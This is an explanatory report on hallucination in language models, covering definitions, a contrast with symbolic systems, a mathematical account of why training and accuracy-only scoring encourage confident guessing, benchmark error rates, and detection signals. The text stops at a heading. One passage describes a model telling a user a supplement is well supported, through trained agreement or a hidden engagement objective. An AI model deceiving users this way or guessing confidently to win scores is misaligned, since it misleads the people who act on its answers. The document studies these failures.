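# Hallucination in language models, how symbolic reasoning systems differ, and how to verify outputs in medicine, law and finance

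## Language models, symbolic systems and what counts as a hallucination

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Some of the text they produce is false or unsupported but reads just like the text that is true. Researchers and journalists call this hallucination. A symbolic system is an older kind of program that uses a fixed procedure to derive answers from facts and rules people have written down explicitly. It can also be wrong, but in different ways. Doctors, lawyers and financial analysts now use language models for work in which one false sentence can harm a patient or ruin a court filing, so they need to know what kind of error they face and which checks would catch it.

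### How each kind of system produces an answer

Given a stretch of text, a language model's network assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the example "So long and thanks for", after which "all" gets a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. If it draws "all", that word is added to the text, the network runs again on the longer text, and "the" now gets 0.77. The loop ends when the program draws a special token that marks the end of the reply.

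The network answers a question because answers tended to follow questions in its training text. No step in this loop looks up a fact. After "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" the token "Charles" is likely, and after "Charles" so is "Darwin". The loop produces a wrong name in the same way when that name is likely.

Training has four stages. In pretraining, the network predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, and the training program adjusts the network's internal numbers (its weights) to make the right token more probable. Instruction tuning continues this training on sample requests paired with suitable replies. Preference alignment uses pairs of replies, one of which a person or another model has judged better, and raises the probability of the better one. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards the model for correct answers to problems, mainly in mathematics,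 where a program can check the answer. These stages differ in how much they favor truth. Preference alignment only needs the chosen reply to be better than the rejected one, so the chosen reply can still be false, as it is in a pair Jurafsky and Martin print on whether ketchup is a smoothie.

Symbolic programs dominated artificial intelligence from about 1965 to the early 1990s, and their descendants still calculate taxes and issue prescribing alerts. A symbolic system has two parts, a knowledge base and an inference procedure. The knowledge base stores facts ("amoxicillin belongs to the penicillin class") and rules, which are if-then statements with blanks ("if a patient is allergic to a class of drugs, and a drug belongs to that class, then the drug is unsafe for that patient"). The inference procedure fills the blanks. It can start from the facts and add every conclusion the rules allow,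 or start from a question and work backwards to the facts that would answer it.

A clinician might ask both systems whether a patient with a penicillin allergy may take amoxicillin. The usual medical answer is no, unless testing has ruled out the allergy, because amoxicillin is a penicillin. The symbolic system finds the allergy in the patient's record and the drug's class in the knowledge base, applies the rule and derives "unsafe". It can print those steps, and a pharmacist can check each one. Logicians call an inference procedure sound if everything it derives follows from the premises. A sound procedure can still fail to give the right answer if a premise is false or if nobody entered the drug's class.

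The language model works from the question and its weights. Its training text surely contains many sentences that connect amoxicillin, penicillin and allergy, so "No" very probably gets most of the probability, and the reply is correct. But the model stores no line about amoxicillin that a pharmacist could open and correct. It also generates the explanation that accompanies the answer, which may not reflect how the answer was produced. For a rarer drug, the model could just as easily produce "Yes" with an equally tidy explanation. Many products now let the model call a search engine or a database first. The reply is still a prediction, but the retrieved text becomes part of the prompt and can make the prediction much better.

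### Confident incorrectness

Definitions of hallucination differ. Jurafsky and Martin define it as the generation of factually incorrect text, especially invented people or facts. The survey *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) adds logical contradiction and fabrication without a reliable basis. Neither definition depends on how the reply is worded. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) restricts the term to confident incorrectness, where "confident" means that the reply contains no explicit expression of doubt.

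They give two reasons. Current models write fluently whether they are right or wrong, so fluency doesn't distinguish wrong answers from right ones. And a wrong answer without a hedge gives the reader no cue to check it. The second reason is decisive in medicine and law, where the damage comes from statements that people act on without checking. Kim and colleagues also asked models for a confidence score between 0% and 100%. Wrong answers came with high scores and refusals with scores near zero, so the scores added little to what the wording already showed.

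A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents without any sign of doubt. Four related things are easy to confuse with it.

If the reply about amoxicillin is "I'm not sure, but it is probably fine", it is wrong and could hurt someone, but it is not a hallucination, because the hedge warns the reader. Kim and colleagues group such low-confidence guesses with "I don't know". A harder case is a page of confident prose that contains a false dose and ends with advice to consult a doctor. That advice applies equally to every sentence, so it marks none of them as doubtful, and the false dose should count as a hallucination. Most evaluations miss this distinction. As *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) points out, they score whether the answer is right, so a confident error and a hedged one get the same score.

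Outdated information is harder to classify. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model whose training data end in September 2023. Asked in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics, the model names Tokyo, although the correct answer by then is Paris. The answer is confident and incorrect, so it fits the wording of the strict definition, but *HalluLens* does not count it as a hallucination because the training data support it.

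It is still worth excluding outdated statements from hallucinations, because the model invented nothing and the remedy is a newer source. The test is whether the statement was ever true, as the Tokyo one was. However, the distinction makes no difference to a patient given wrong information, and the two errors tend to occur together. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) labels stale recall separately from confabulation, and of the six models it tested, the one with the earliest training cutoff had the most of both. A model without the current value may reproduce the old one or make one up. The cutoff is also hard to establish. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found several models with more than one partial cutoff, and it warns that a model can rely on recently superseded medical knowledge without any outward sign.

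Readers cannot distinguish deliberate deception from hallucination by the output alone, because both can produce the same sentence. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model may have lacked accurate information and produced a plausible completion. It may have had access to negative evidence but agreed with the user anyway, because training rewarded agreement. Or it may have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that is served by the user's false belief.

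Shi and colleagues call a falsehood strategic deception only if there is evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents misleading the user as a means to it, and selected the output for that reason. One way to get such evidence is to change the incentive and see whether the falsehood disappears. They use "deception" more broadly for a continuum that includes hallucination at its unintended end. Other papers separate error from deception more firmly. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) codes ordinary factual error as its own category and does not accept a contradiction alone as proof of deceit. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty, meaning agreement between a model's statements and its own beliefs, separately from accuracy. A model can be honest in this sense but wrong, which is presumably the case for most hallucinations.

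In the last borderline case, a true statement counts as a hallucination because the task is to report what a supplied document says. In another example from Bang and colleagues, the user provides a text that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars and asks where, according to the text, the Games took place. The model answers Paris, where they were actually held. Bang and colleagues call this an "intrinsic" hallucination, meaning that it conflicts with the input. The answer is wrong because the user asked about the text. Similarly, if a contract cites the wrong statute and the model's summary silently substitutes the right one, the lawyer never learns that the contract contains a mistake. A reply that departs from the document is not a hallucination if it openly marks the departure.

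Some researchers would go further and define every hallucination by the model's own sources. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) summarises the argument that factuality needs an outside authority to settle what is true, whereas hallucination can be judged against the evidence the model was supposed to use. This definition works well for a supplied document but badly for training data, which the developers of closed models do not disclose. Bang and colleagues have to assume that Wikipedia was in the training data, and they test the limits of that data with questions about things that do not exist. A hospital or a law firm can check a statement against real-world facts or a file, but not against a training corpus.

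### The re-elicitation test

Similar wrong answers may have different causes. The model may lack the fact, or it may have the fact but fail to produce it under one particular wording. To distinguish these causes, Kim and colleagues ask a question with a known answer in its original form, then repeat it with paraphrases that keep the meaning and add no hints, different instructions about the form of the answer, and different settings for random sampling. Each reply is correct, expresses uncertainty, or commits to a wrong answer. They label the cause based on the pattern across all the replies, including the original one.

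| Original reply | All replies taken together | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Not needed | No hallucination |
| Not correct | At least one is correct | Semantic illusion |
| Not correct | None is correct, at least one expresses uncertainty | Expressed uncertainty |
| Not correct | None is correct, none expresses uncertainty | Confabulation |

The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. For example, when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people readily answer two, even though they know it was Noah. "Confabulation" is a clinical term for the false accounts that some patients with brain damage give to fill gaps in memory, without intending to deceive. In language models, the prediction is that rewording can often fix a semantic illusion, while a confabulation needs outside knowledge or retraining.

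The experiments tested two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on trivia and other short factual questions, with up to 30 paraphrases per question. About ten paraphrases were enough to produce labels that agreed with those from the full set at a Cohen's kappa of roughly 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The labels were also more stable than the replies. Across settings of the random draw, Llama's wording was identical only 34% of the time, but its labels agreed 85% of the time. To check that the paraphrases did not leak answers, Kim and colleagues compared the probability of the right answer given the paraphrase with its probability given the original question, and found almost no difference.

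The confabulation rate is an upper bound on the share of questions the model cannot answer correctly under any wording. Testing more paraphrases can lower the rate but never raise it, because one correct answer is enough to reclassify a confabulation as a semantic illusion. Some questions counted as confabulations therefore have a wording that works but that nobody has found yet. Such wordings are scarce even for semantic illusions. In the median case, Gemma answered correctly on 17% of the 30 paraphrases (about five) and Llama on 13% (about four).

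The bound deserves some caution, because a lucky guess also counts as access. On a yes-or-no question like the one about amoxicillin, a model guessing at random would give at least one right answer in ten further tries with probability 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, which is over 99.9%. The test would then indicate a semantic illusion even though the model didn't know the answer. With a hundred equally likely answers, the probability drops to about 10%. The test therefore suits questions about names, dates and amounts, and a clinical yes-or-no question should first be rewritten to ask for the drug's class.

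The labels also don't fully match the definition they are meant to apply, because they describe a model's results on a question and its paraphrases, not the particular reply a user saw. If the model replies "I don't know" to the original question but answers one paraphrase correctly, the question counts as a semantic illusion, and therefore as a hallucination, although the user received no false statement. Conversely, a confident falsehood is labelled expressed uncertainty if the model answers no variant correctly and replies "I don't know" to at least one.

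When the instructions asked only for an answer, 36% of the wrongly answered questions were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty. When Kim and colleagues added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know", confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%. This suggests that the model would have admitted ignorance in most of the apparent confabulations if invited to. That is useful to know when writing instructions for a model, but it doesn't protect a user who asks a question without the added instruction.

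### What researchers have been measuring

Kim and colleagues also reviewed all 91 text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Another 40% counted any factual error, 21% used the term for unfaithfulness to a source, and 4% used it for inconsistency within a reply. Of the 91 papers, 15% concluded that a model needed outside knowledge, most of them without testing a rephrased question.

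Researchers seem to want hallucination distinguished from uncertainty. Of 24 first authors surveyed before they had seen the proposed taxonomy, 23 said the two should be kept apart, and four said their own work had done so. The sample is small and self-selected, and the audit's coding involves judgement. For example, it places *HalluLens* under "any factual error", although Bang and colleagues argue at length that hallucination and factual error differ. Moving a few papers between categories would not change the main finding that a published "hallucination rate" can mean any of several quantities, so two rates are comparable only if they use the same definition.

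Researchers disagree about the term "hallucination", which critics say suggests a mind with faulty perceptions. Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 study of researchers' views in which about 40% preferred "fabrication". Others have argued for calling the whole phenomenon "confabulation". The philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater proposed "bullshit", in Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without regard to whether it is true. On their account, the term covers a model's true statements as well as its false ones. Kim and colleagues keep "hallucination" as the general term and reserve "confabulation" for errors that persist through every rephrasing because, they say, the clinical meaning of "confabulation" is specific to missing or inaccessible memories.

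## Why language models state false things fluently

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, explain confident falsehoods with a mathematical argument about training and a simpler one about exams. They open with an example from November 2025, when they asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude named an investment fund. A correct answer was "Production Guild of Great Britain", and "I don't know" would also have been acceptable.

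They argue that pretraining leaves a network with errors of this kind even if every sentence in the training text is true. They say later training could remove many of these errors but doesn't remove enough, because developers choose between models using tests that reward guessing. The first claim is a theorem, while the second is an argument about incentives and has weaker evidence. Three of the four authors work or used to work at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

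### Generating text and judging text

The theorem compares generating a valid text with judging whether a given text is valid. Generating should be at least as hard as judging, because a model that produced only valid texts would, in effect, already have separated them from the invalid ones.

To make this exact, Kalai and colleagues assume a finite set of plausible texts, divided into valid texts, V, and errors, E. A text with at least one falsehood belongs to E, and "I don't know" belongs to V. They also assume that the training text contains no errors. This assumption favors the model, since real training text contains many falsehoods, which should lead to more errors.

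Any language model can serve as a judge. The network gives every text a probability, so one can label a text valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and invalid otherwise. The test for this judge is a mixture: half of it comes from the training distribution, which is all valid, and half comes from E, with every error equally likely. The share of the mixture that the judge labels wrongly is the misclassification rate, err_iiv (for "is it valid"). The share of the model's own output that falls in E is the generative error rate, err. Theorem 1 connects the two:

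err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The first correction term, |V|/|E|, is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is small when errors far outnumber valid texts, as with a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates for one right date. The second, δ, compares the model with its training data on the texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. It is the absolute difference between those texts' total probability under the model and their total frequency in the training distribution.

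The proof handles the judge's two kinds of mistake separately. The first is accepting an error. When this happens, the model generates that error with a probability above 1/|E|, while the error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the mixture. So every accepted error adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

Now suppose the judge rejects some valid texts. These texts all lie below the threshold. The model must generate texts from below the threshold as often as the training distribution does, to within δ. But it gives each valid text there a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together these texts have a probability of at most |V|/|E|. Any other text it generates from below the threshold is an error.

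The bound is very tight in the case of a single birthday. Ignoring "I don't know" answers for now, suppose a model has no information about someone's date of birth and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. The threshold is 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the right one. It is wrong on the valid half of the mixture and right on the other half, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date lies above the threshold, so δ is 0. The theorem gives err ≥ 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

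A model can avoid errors without violating the bound if δ is large. For example, a model that answered "I don't know" to every question about birthdays would never be wrong, but its δ would be close to 1 because it would always give a reply that may be rare in the training text.

Pretraining tends to reduce this gap, δ. It minimizes cross-entropy, which is low when the model gives high probability to the texts in the training data. Kalai and colleagues consider multiplying the probabilities of all texts above the threshold by a factor s, then rescaling all probabilities to total 1. They show that the slope of the cross-entropy with respect to s has magnitude δ at s = 1. If δ is not zero, a small change in s in one direction would lower the cross-entropy, so training has not reached a minimum. The argument requires only that the network be flexible enough to make that adjustment. A small δ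 is a weak form of calibration and requires no knowledge, since a model that gave every text the same probability would have a δ of 0.

Theorem 1 holds for any model, but the reason for expecting a small δ applies only to pretraining. Kalai and colleagues expect a well-behaved model to be poorly calibrated in this sense after later training, because abstentions will be much more common in its answers than in its training text.

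### Facts that appear once

The bound is higher when the texts are harder to judge. Spelling follows patterns, so a network that has processed enough text can tell "greetings" from "greatings". But learning a thousand people's birthdays does not help it predict another person's, because birthdays follow no pattern.

For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on a model's error rate from the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. Suppose two in every ten birthday mentions in the training text are the only mention of that person's birthday, for example in an obituary. The singleton rate is then 20%, and a model pretrained on this text should give a wrong date for at least about 20% of birthday questions.

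The errors come from facts that were never in the training text, not from facts that appeared in it only once. The singleton rate, which is the share of facts that appeared only once, estimates how common the missing facts are. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the items in a sample turned up only once, the chance that the next item will be new is about a fifth.

The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* uses the fact that the right answer to an unseen question might as well be drawn at random after training ends, so no training method can beat chance at recognizing it. The supplement also constructs a model that memorizes every fact in the training text, including singletons, which are facts that appear only once. On unseen questions, the model abstains as often as the training distribution does and otherwise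 picks an answer at random. Its error rate is close to the singleton rate, so the proof's lower bound on the error rate can't be raised much.

The full bound has correction terms. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the singleton rate, min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has (364 for birthdays) and N is the number of training examples. With a billion examples, a singleton rate of 20% and δ = 0, the bound comes to about 19%. With a million examples it is only about 8%. The simple version, 20% singletons and 20% errors, is therefore a statement about very large bodies of text.

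The theorem also assumes that users ask about each fact as often as the training text mentions it. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and expect even more errors when it doesn't hold. There could also be fewer errors, if users mostly ask about famous people. Kalai and colleagues cite experiments by Miao and Kearns (2026) as largely confirming the relationship between hallucinations, singletons and calibration.

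Nearly all country capitals, by contrast, appear many times in the training text, so the singleton rate is about zero and the bound sets no meaningful minimum on the error rate. Models rarely get capitals wrong. A question about one clause in an old contract, or about a figure in a small company's accounts, is much more like the obituary example, because the answer probably appears rarely in the training text, if at all.

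### Errors that rare facts do not explain

Language models are notorious for inventing references, which this explanation doesn't account for. Authors want people to find their work, so a paper's title tends to appear many times, in journals, on personal web pages, in CVs and in other papers' reference lists. The singleton rate for references should therefore be low.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, which sets only a minimum. Kalai and colleagues suggest a different cause, that the network represents the facts poorly. A database built from the same training text would store each title exactly, whereas a network stores it only as a contribution to billions of weights and can blend it with similar titles. They do not test this possibility.

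"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proves that a model can be forced into errors by the way it represents text. Its example is the trigram model, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicts each word from the two words before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" should end with "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" should end with "his mind". Both prompts end in the same two words, so the model can't distinguish them. If the prompts are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on. Modern networks have a milder version of this problem when counting letters, because they receive text as tokens rather than letters.

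In the re-elicitation test, an unseen fact should lead to a confabulation and a poorly represented one to a semantic illusion. When Kim and colleagues asked only for an answer, 62% of the wrongly answered questions were semantic illusions. Lucky guesses inflate that figure, but it still suggests that the singleton argument explains only some of the errors, at least in the two small models they tested.

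### Scoring that rewards guessing

Later training could teach a model to decline to answer questions about birthdays it never saw. Kalai and colleagues say this happens too little because of how models are scored.

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a model asked for someone's birthday. If the model guesses "September 10", it has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point, but if it abstains, it has no chance. Under this rule, abstaining is never the best choice, no matter how unsure the model is.

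The effect shows up in a comparison of two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Kalai and colleagues found that o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. o4-mini ranks first by accuracy, although it made nearly four times as many errors. GPT-5-mini scored lower because it declined more questions. When the prompt stated that errors carried no penalty and asked for a best guess, GPT-5-mini answered almost everything and got 21.8% right, against 20.2% for o4-mini.

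"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for admitting ignorance. Even under WildBench's grading instructions, a reply that fails to help would score 3 or 4 out of 10 and a fair reply that contains hallucinations would score 5 or 6, so a model may still lose points by admitting ignorance instead of guessing.

Kalai and colleagues argue that developers effectively optimize these scores when they select data, architectures and algorithms. This is the weak point in their argument. It is plausible, and reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers also favors guessing over abstaining. But they do not train one model under each scoring rule and compare the results, so the size of the effect is unknown.

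An old remedy is to deduct points for errors. Let a right answer score 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. A model that is right with probability p then scores p − (1 − p)L on average if it answers. That is above zero only if p is greater than

t = L/(1 + L)

With L = 3, the threshold is 75%. A model that is 60% sure would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining, so it should abstain. At 80%, it would average 0.2 by guessing, so it should answer. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. For a chosen threshold t, the penalty is L = t/(1 − t). A hospital that wants an answer only if it is at least 99% likely to be right is in effect counting one wrong answer as heavily as 99 right ones.

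A model can't adjust to a hidden penalty. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. Under a closed rubric, the question doesn't mention scoring.

### The SimpleQA experiment

To find out whether open rubrics would change which systems look best, Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models of the time with and without a simple method for reducing hallucinations. In this method, the model answers each SimpleQA question twice, then judges whether the two answers are consistent. If they are, the system returns the first answer. Otherwise, it returns "I don't know". Each cell of the table gives the average score per question, first for the model alone and then with the consistency check.

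| Model | Closed rubric, L = 0 | Closed rubric, L = 1 | Open rubric, L = 0 | Open rubric, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

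The first column is ordinary accuracy, which the check lowers for every model. The second column scores the same replies as right answers minus wrong ones, so subtracting it from the first gives the number of wrong answers. Without the check, Grok 4 gave about 49 right and 47 wrong answers per 100 questions. With the check, it gave 36 right and 15 wrong. This is a large improvement for anyone who acts on the answers, but the model would drop 13 points on a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy.

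With open rubrics, the check raises every score, including accuracy. But when L = 0 the prompt tells the model never to abstain, so Kalai and colleagues used a different check, in which the model picks the better of its two answers. That procedure might well have raised accuracy under a closed rubric too. The experiment therefore supports a narrower conclusion, that if the prompt states the penalty for errors, a developer can build a single system that guesses when there is no penalty and abstains when the penalty is high, without losing points in either case.

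The results for larger penalties matter more for medicine and law. With L = 3 and L = 9, all four models had negative average scores without the check, so each would have done better by declining every question. With one exception, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough. Users could not have relied on them to follow an instruction like "answer only if you are more than 90% sure".

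### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli reached a more pessimistic conclusion from the theory of computation in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024). They treat a language model as a computable function that turns prompts into replies, and the truth as another computable function, f, that gives the one correct reply to each prompt. By their definition, a model hallucinates if its reply to at least one prompt differs from f's.

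For any list of models that a program could generate, there is a function f, defining the correct answer to each prompt, that every model on the list gets wrong at least once. If all the prompts are also put in a list, f can be chosen so that its answer to the first prompt differs from the first model's reply, its answer to the second prompt differs from the second model's, and so on. If f's answer to each prompt also differs from the replies of all the models earlier in the list, every model is wrong on infinitely many prompts.

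This proof has less bearing on practice than the paper's title suggests. It defines the correct answers to make the models fail, so it doesn't show how often a model will be wrong about drugs or case law. Because f allows only one correct reply per prompt, "I don't know" counts as a hallucination whenever f gives a different reply. If only confident falsehoods count as hallucinations, the proof doesn't apply to a model that abstains.

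OpenAI replies that hallucinations are not inevitable, because language models can abstain when uncertain. This is logically correct, since a table of known answers that returns "I don't know" for everything else never hallucinates. Theorem 1 allows for such a system through its δ term. Abstaining does not always require a large model either. In OpenAI's example, a model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model that knows a little has to work out how confident to be.

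But abstaining also loses correct answers. In the SimpleQA experiment, the consistency check removed about 19 of Gemini 3 Pro's 28 wrong answers per 100 questions, along with 10 right ones. It missed the other 9 wrong answers. Web search and larger models leave fewer questions on which a model must either guess or abstain, but some questions, such as those about an unlisted birthday, have no answer that anyone could find. Hallucination is therefore avoidable in principle, but a model that attempts as many hard questions as its users would like will still hallucinate on some of them.

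Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge limits to their remedy. Users rarely state a penalty for errors, so a closed rubric is more like ordinary use, where a model would have to work out for itself that an error about an elevator's load limit is worse than one about an acronym. Open rubrics don't test this. The proposed scoring also has only three categories (right, wrong and abstention), with no place for "I would guess", which is often the most useful thing a model could tell a lawyer who will look the point up anyway.

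### Error rates in late 2026

*AA-Omniscience* tests factual recall with 6,000 questions in six fields, including health, law and business. Artificial Analysis, the benchmarking firm that created it, runs the test itself and doesn't rely on developers' figures. The paper that introduced the test, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), gives much the same reason for penalizing errors as Kalai and colleagues do: most benchmarks reward guessing over abstention.

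The firm publishes three numbers for each model. Accuracy is the share of all questions the model answers correctly. The net score is right answers minus wrong answers per 100 questions, which amounts to a penalty of L = 1. The "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions.

The hallucination rate is easy to misunderstand because it covers only the questions a model failed to answer correctly. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis recorded an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86% for GPT-5.5. Out of every 100 questions, the model failed to answer 43 correctly. It gave wrong answers to 86% of those 43, or about 37, and declined or partly answered the other 6. Live in the Future's *GPT-5.5 Tops Every AI Benchmark. It Also Hallucinates More Than Any Competitor* divided 86 by 57 and concluded that the model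 gave 1.51 false answers for every correct one. The correct ratio is 37 to 57, or about 0.65.

Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the hallucination rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. The figures below are for 100 questions, calculated from the published accuracies, rates and net scores. They are rounded and could be off by about one.

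| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | "Hallucination rate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (September 2026) | 59 | 38 | 3 | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 63 | 19 | 18 | 51% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | 67 | 24 | 9 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December 2026) | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the fewest wrong answers in the table, but its hallucination rate is higher than GPT-6 Astra's because the rate is calculated only over questions a model didn't answer correctly, and Claude Fable 5.2 has few of those. Its figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, where its net score is 67, compared with a best score of 4.8 for any model in the original 2025 results. The improvement is larger than it looks because v1.1, an October 2026 revision, removed questions that most models had come to answer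 correctly.

A low hallucination rate doesn't imply much knowledge either. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the test in August 2026, at 1%. A model can reach such a rate by declining to answer nearly everything it doesn't know. In December the lowest rate was 4%, for two versions of Gemini 4. Whatever their accuracy, they can't have given more than about 4 wrong answers per 100 questions. They also can't have got more than about two thirds of the questions right, because that would have put their net scores in the top three, and Claude Fable 5.2 holds all three places at different settings.

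Which of these models is better depends on the penalty L. With L = 1, Claude Fable 5.2 scores highest. With L = 9, it gains 79 points for right answers but loses 108 for its 12 errors, for a total of −29. The Gemini models lose at most about 36 points for errors, so they score higher than Claude if they get even one question in ten right. A hospital that planned to use a model without search or any other check could easily pick the wrong one if it ranked them by net score.

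At least one prominent leaderboard now counts errors. According to Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, version 5.0 of Artificial Analysis' main index gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to the non-hallucination rate, which is 100% minus the hallucination rate. If the index simply adds the weighted percentages, a model with 50 right answers, 25 wrong ones and 25 abstentions gets 5 points for accuracy and 2.5 for its non-hallucination rate. If it instead guessed on the 25 questions it had declined and got 5 of them right, it would get 5.5 points for accuracy and none for its non-hallucination rate. Guessing would lower its score by 2 points in this example, although it would raise the model's rank on a list sorted by accuracy.

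Newer models don't always guess less. Anthropic reports that, without access to sources, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains from factual questions less often than Mythos 5. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower.

Developers' own hallucination figures can measure something different from independent tests. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a score of 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark", while the same model has a rate of 51% at Artificial Analysis. OpenAI's benchmark appears to cover false claims the model makes about its own capabilities. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that the figure went from 4.2% to 2% and back in little more than a day. Two Stanford researchers told her that OpenAI's technical documentation didn't even include the number of test items.

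OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a separate test of factual errors, using conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a mistake. Astra does substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol, both in how often it makes any error and in how often it repeats the flagged one. OpenAI warns that the absolute rates should be much higher than in ordinary use, because it picked conversations especially prone to hallucination.

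## Signals that separate a fabricated answer from a correct one

Claude Fable 5.2 gave 79 right answers and 12 wrong ones per 100 questions on AA-Omniscience. It would be much safer to use if a signal marked the 12 wrong ones. A reader can check the wording for signs of error, ask the model how sure it is, or ask the question again. Someone who runs the model can also read each token's probability and the activations, which are the numbers the network's layers compute to produce those probabilities. Researchers test a signal by turning it into a suspicion score and comparing the scores of wrong and right answers.

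The usual measure of success is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one, with a tie counting as half. For example, if three wrong answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two right answers score 0.5 and 0.1, five of the six possible pairs are in the correct order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5. Because AUROC measures only ranking, it doesn't reflect how common errors are, although that matters a great deal in practice.

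### Wording and stated confidence

The amount of detail in an answer is a poor guide to whether it is true. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) includes a legal answer in which the words "at his residence in San Diego" are invented, though nothing in their style indicates this. Length and phrasing do correlate with correctness within one set of test questions. But a detector that relies on them tends to fail on other sets, according to *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues, 2026).

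An explicit hedge is a real warning, but a hallucination by definition has none. Asking the model for a confidence level doesn't solve this, because wrong answers tend to come with high scores. The same bias appeared when Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Google's small open model Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew particular athletes, films, cities and songs. The model leaned towards "Yes" even for the ones where it had got every tested fact wrong.

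Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, measured how well models predict their own success. Each model attempted a mathematics question five times, and the researchers counted the question as solvable if at least one attempt was right. Separately, the model had to choose, before answering, whether to solve the question itself or hand it to a stronger system. The researchers scored these choices by macro F1, which weights the two kinds of decision equally and has a maximum of 1. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, scored 0.51. A model that could solve 82% of the questions would score about 0.45 by attempting all of them, so Qwen3-4B's choices were of little use.

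Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct predictions raised the score to 0.80 and preserved the model's mathematical ability. Fine-tuning on the labels alone lowered the score to 0.41, and the model kept only 13% of its problem-solving performance. A model's stated confidence can therefore be informative, at least in mathematics, if developers have trained for it, but users can't see whether they have.

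### Token probability

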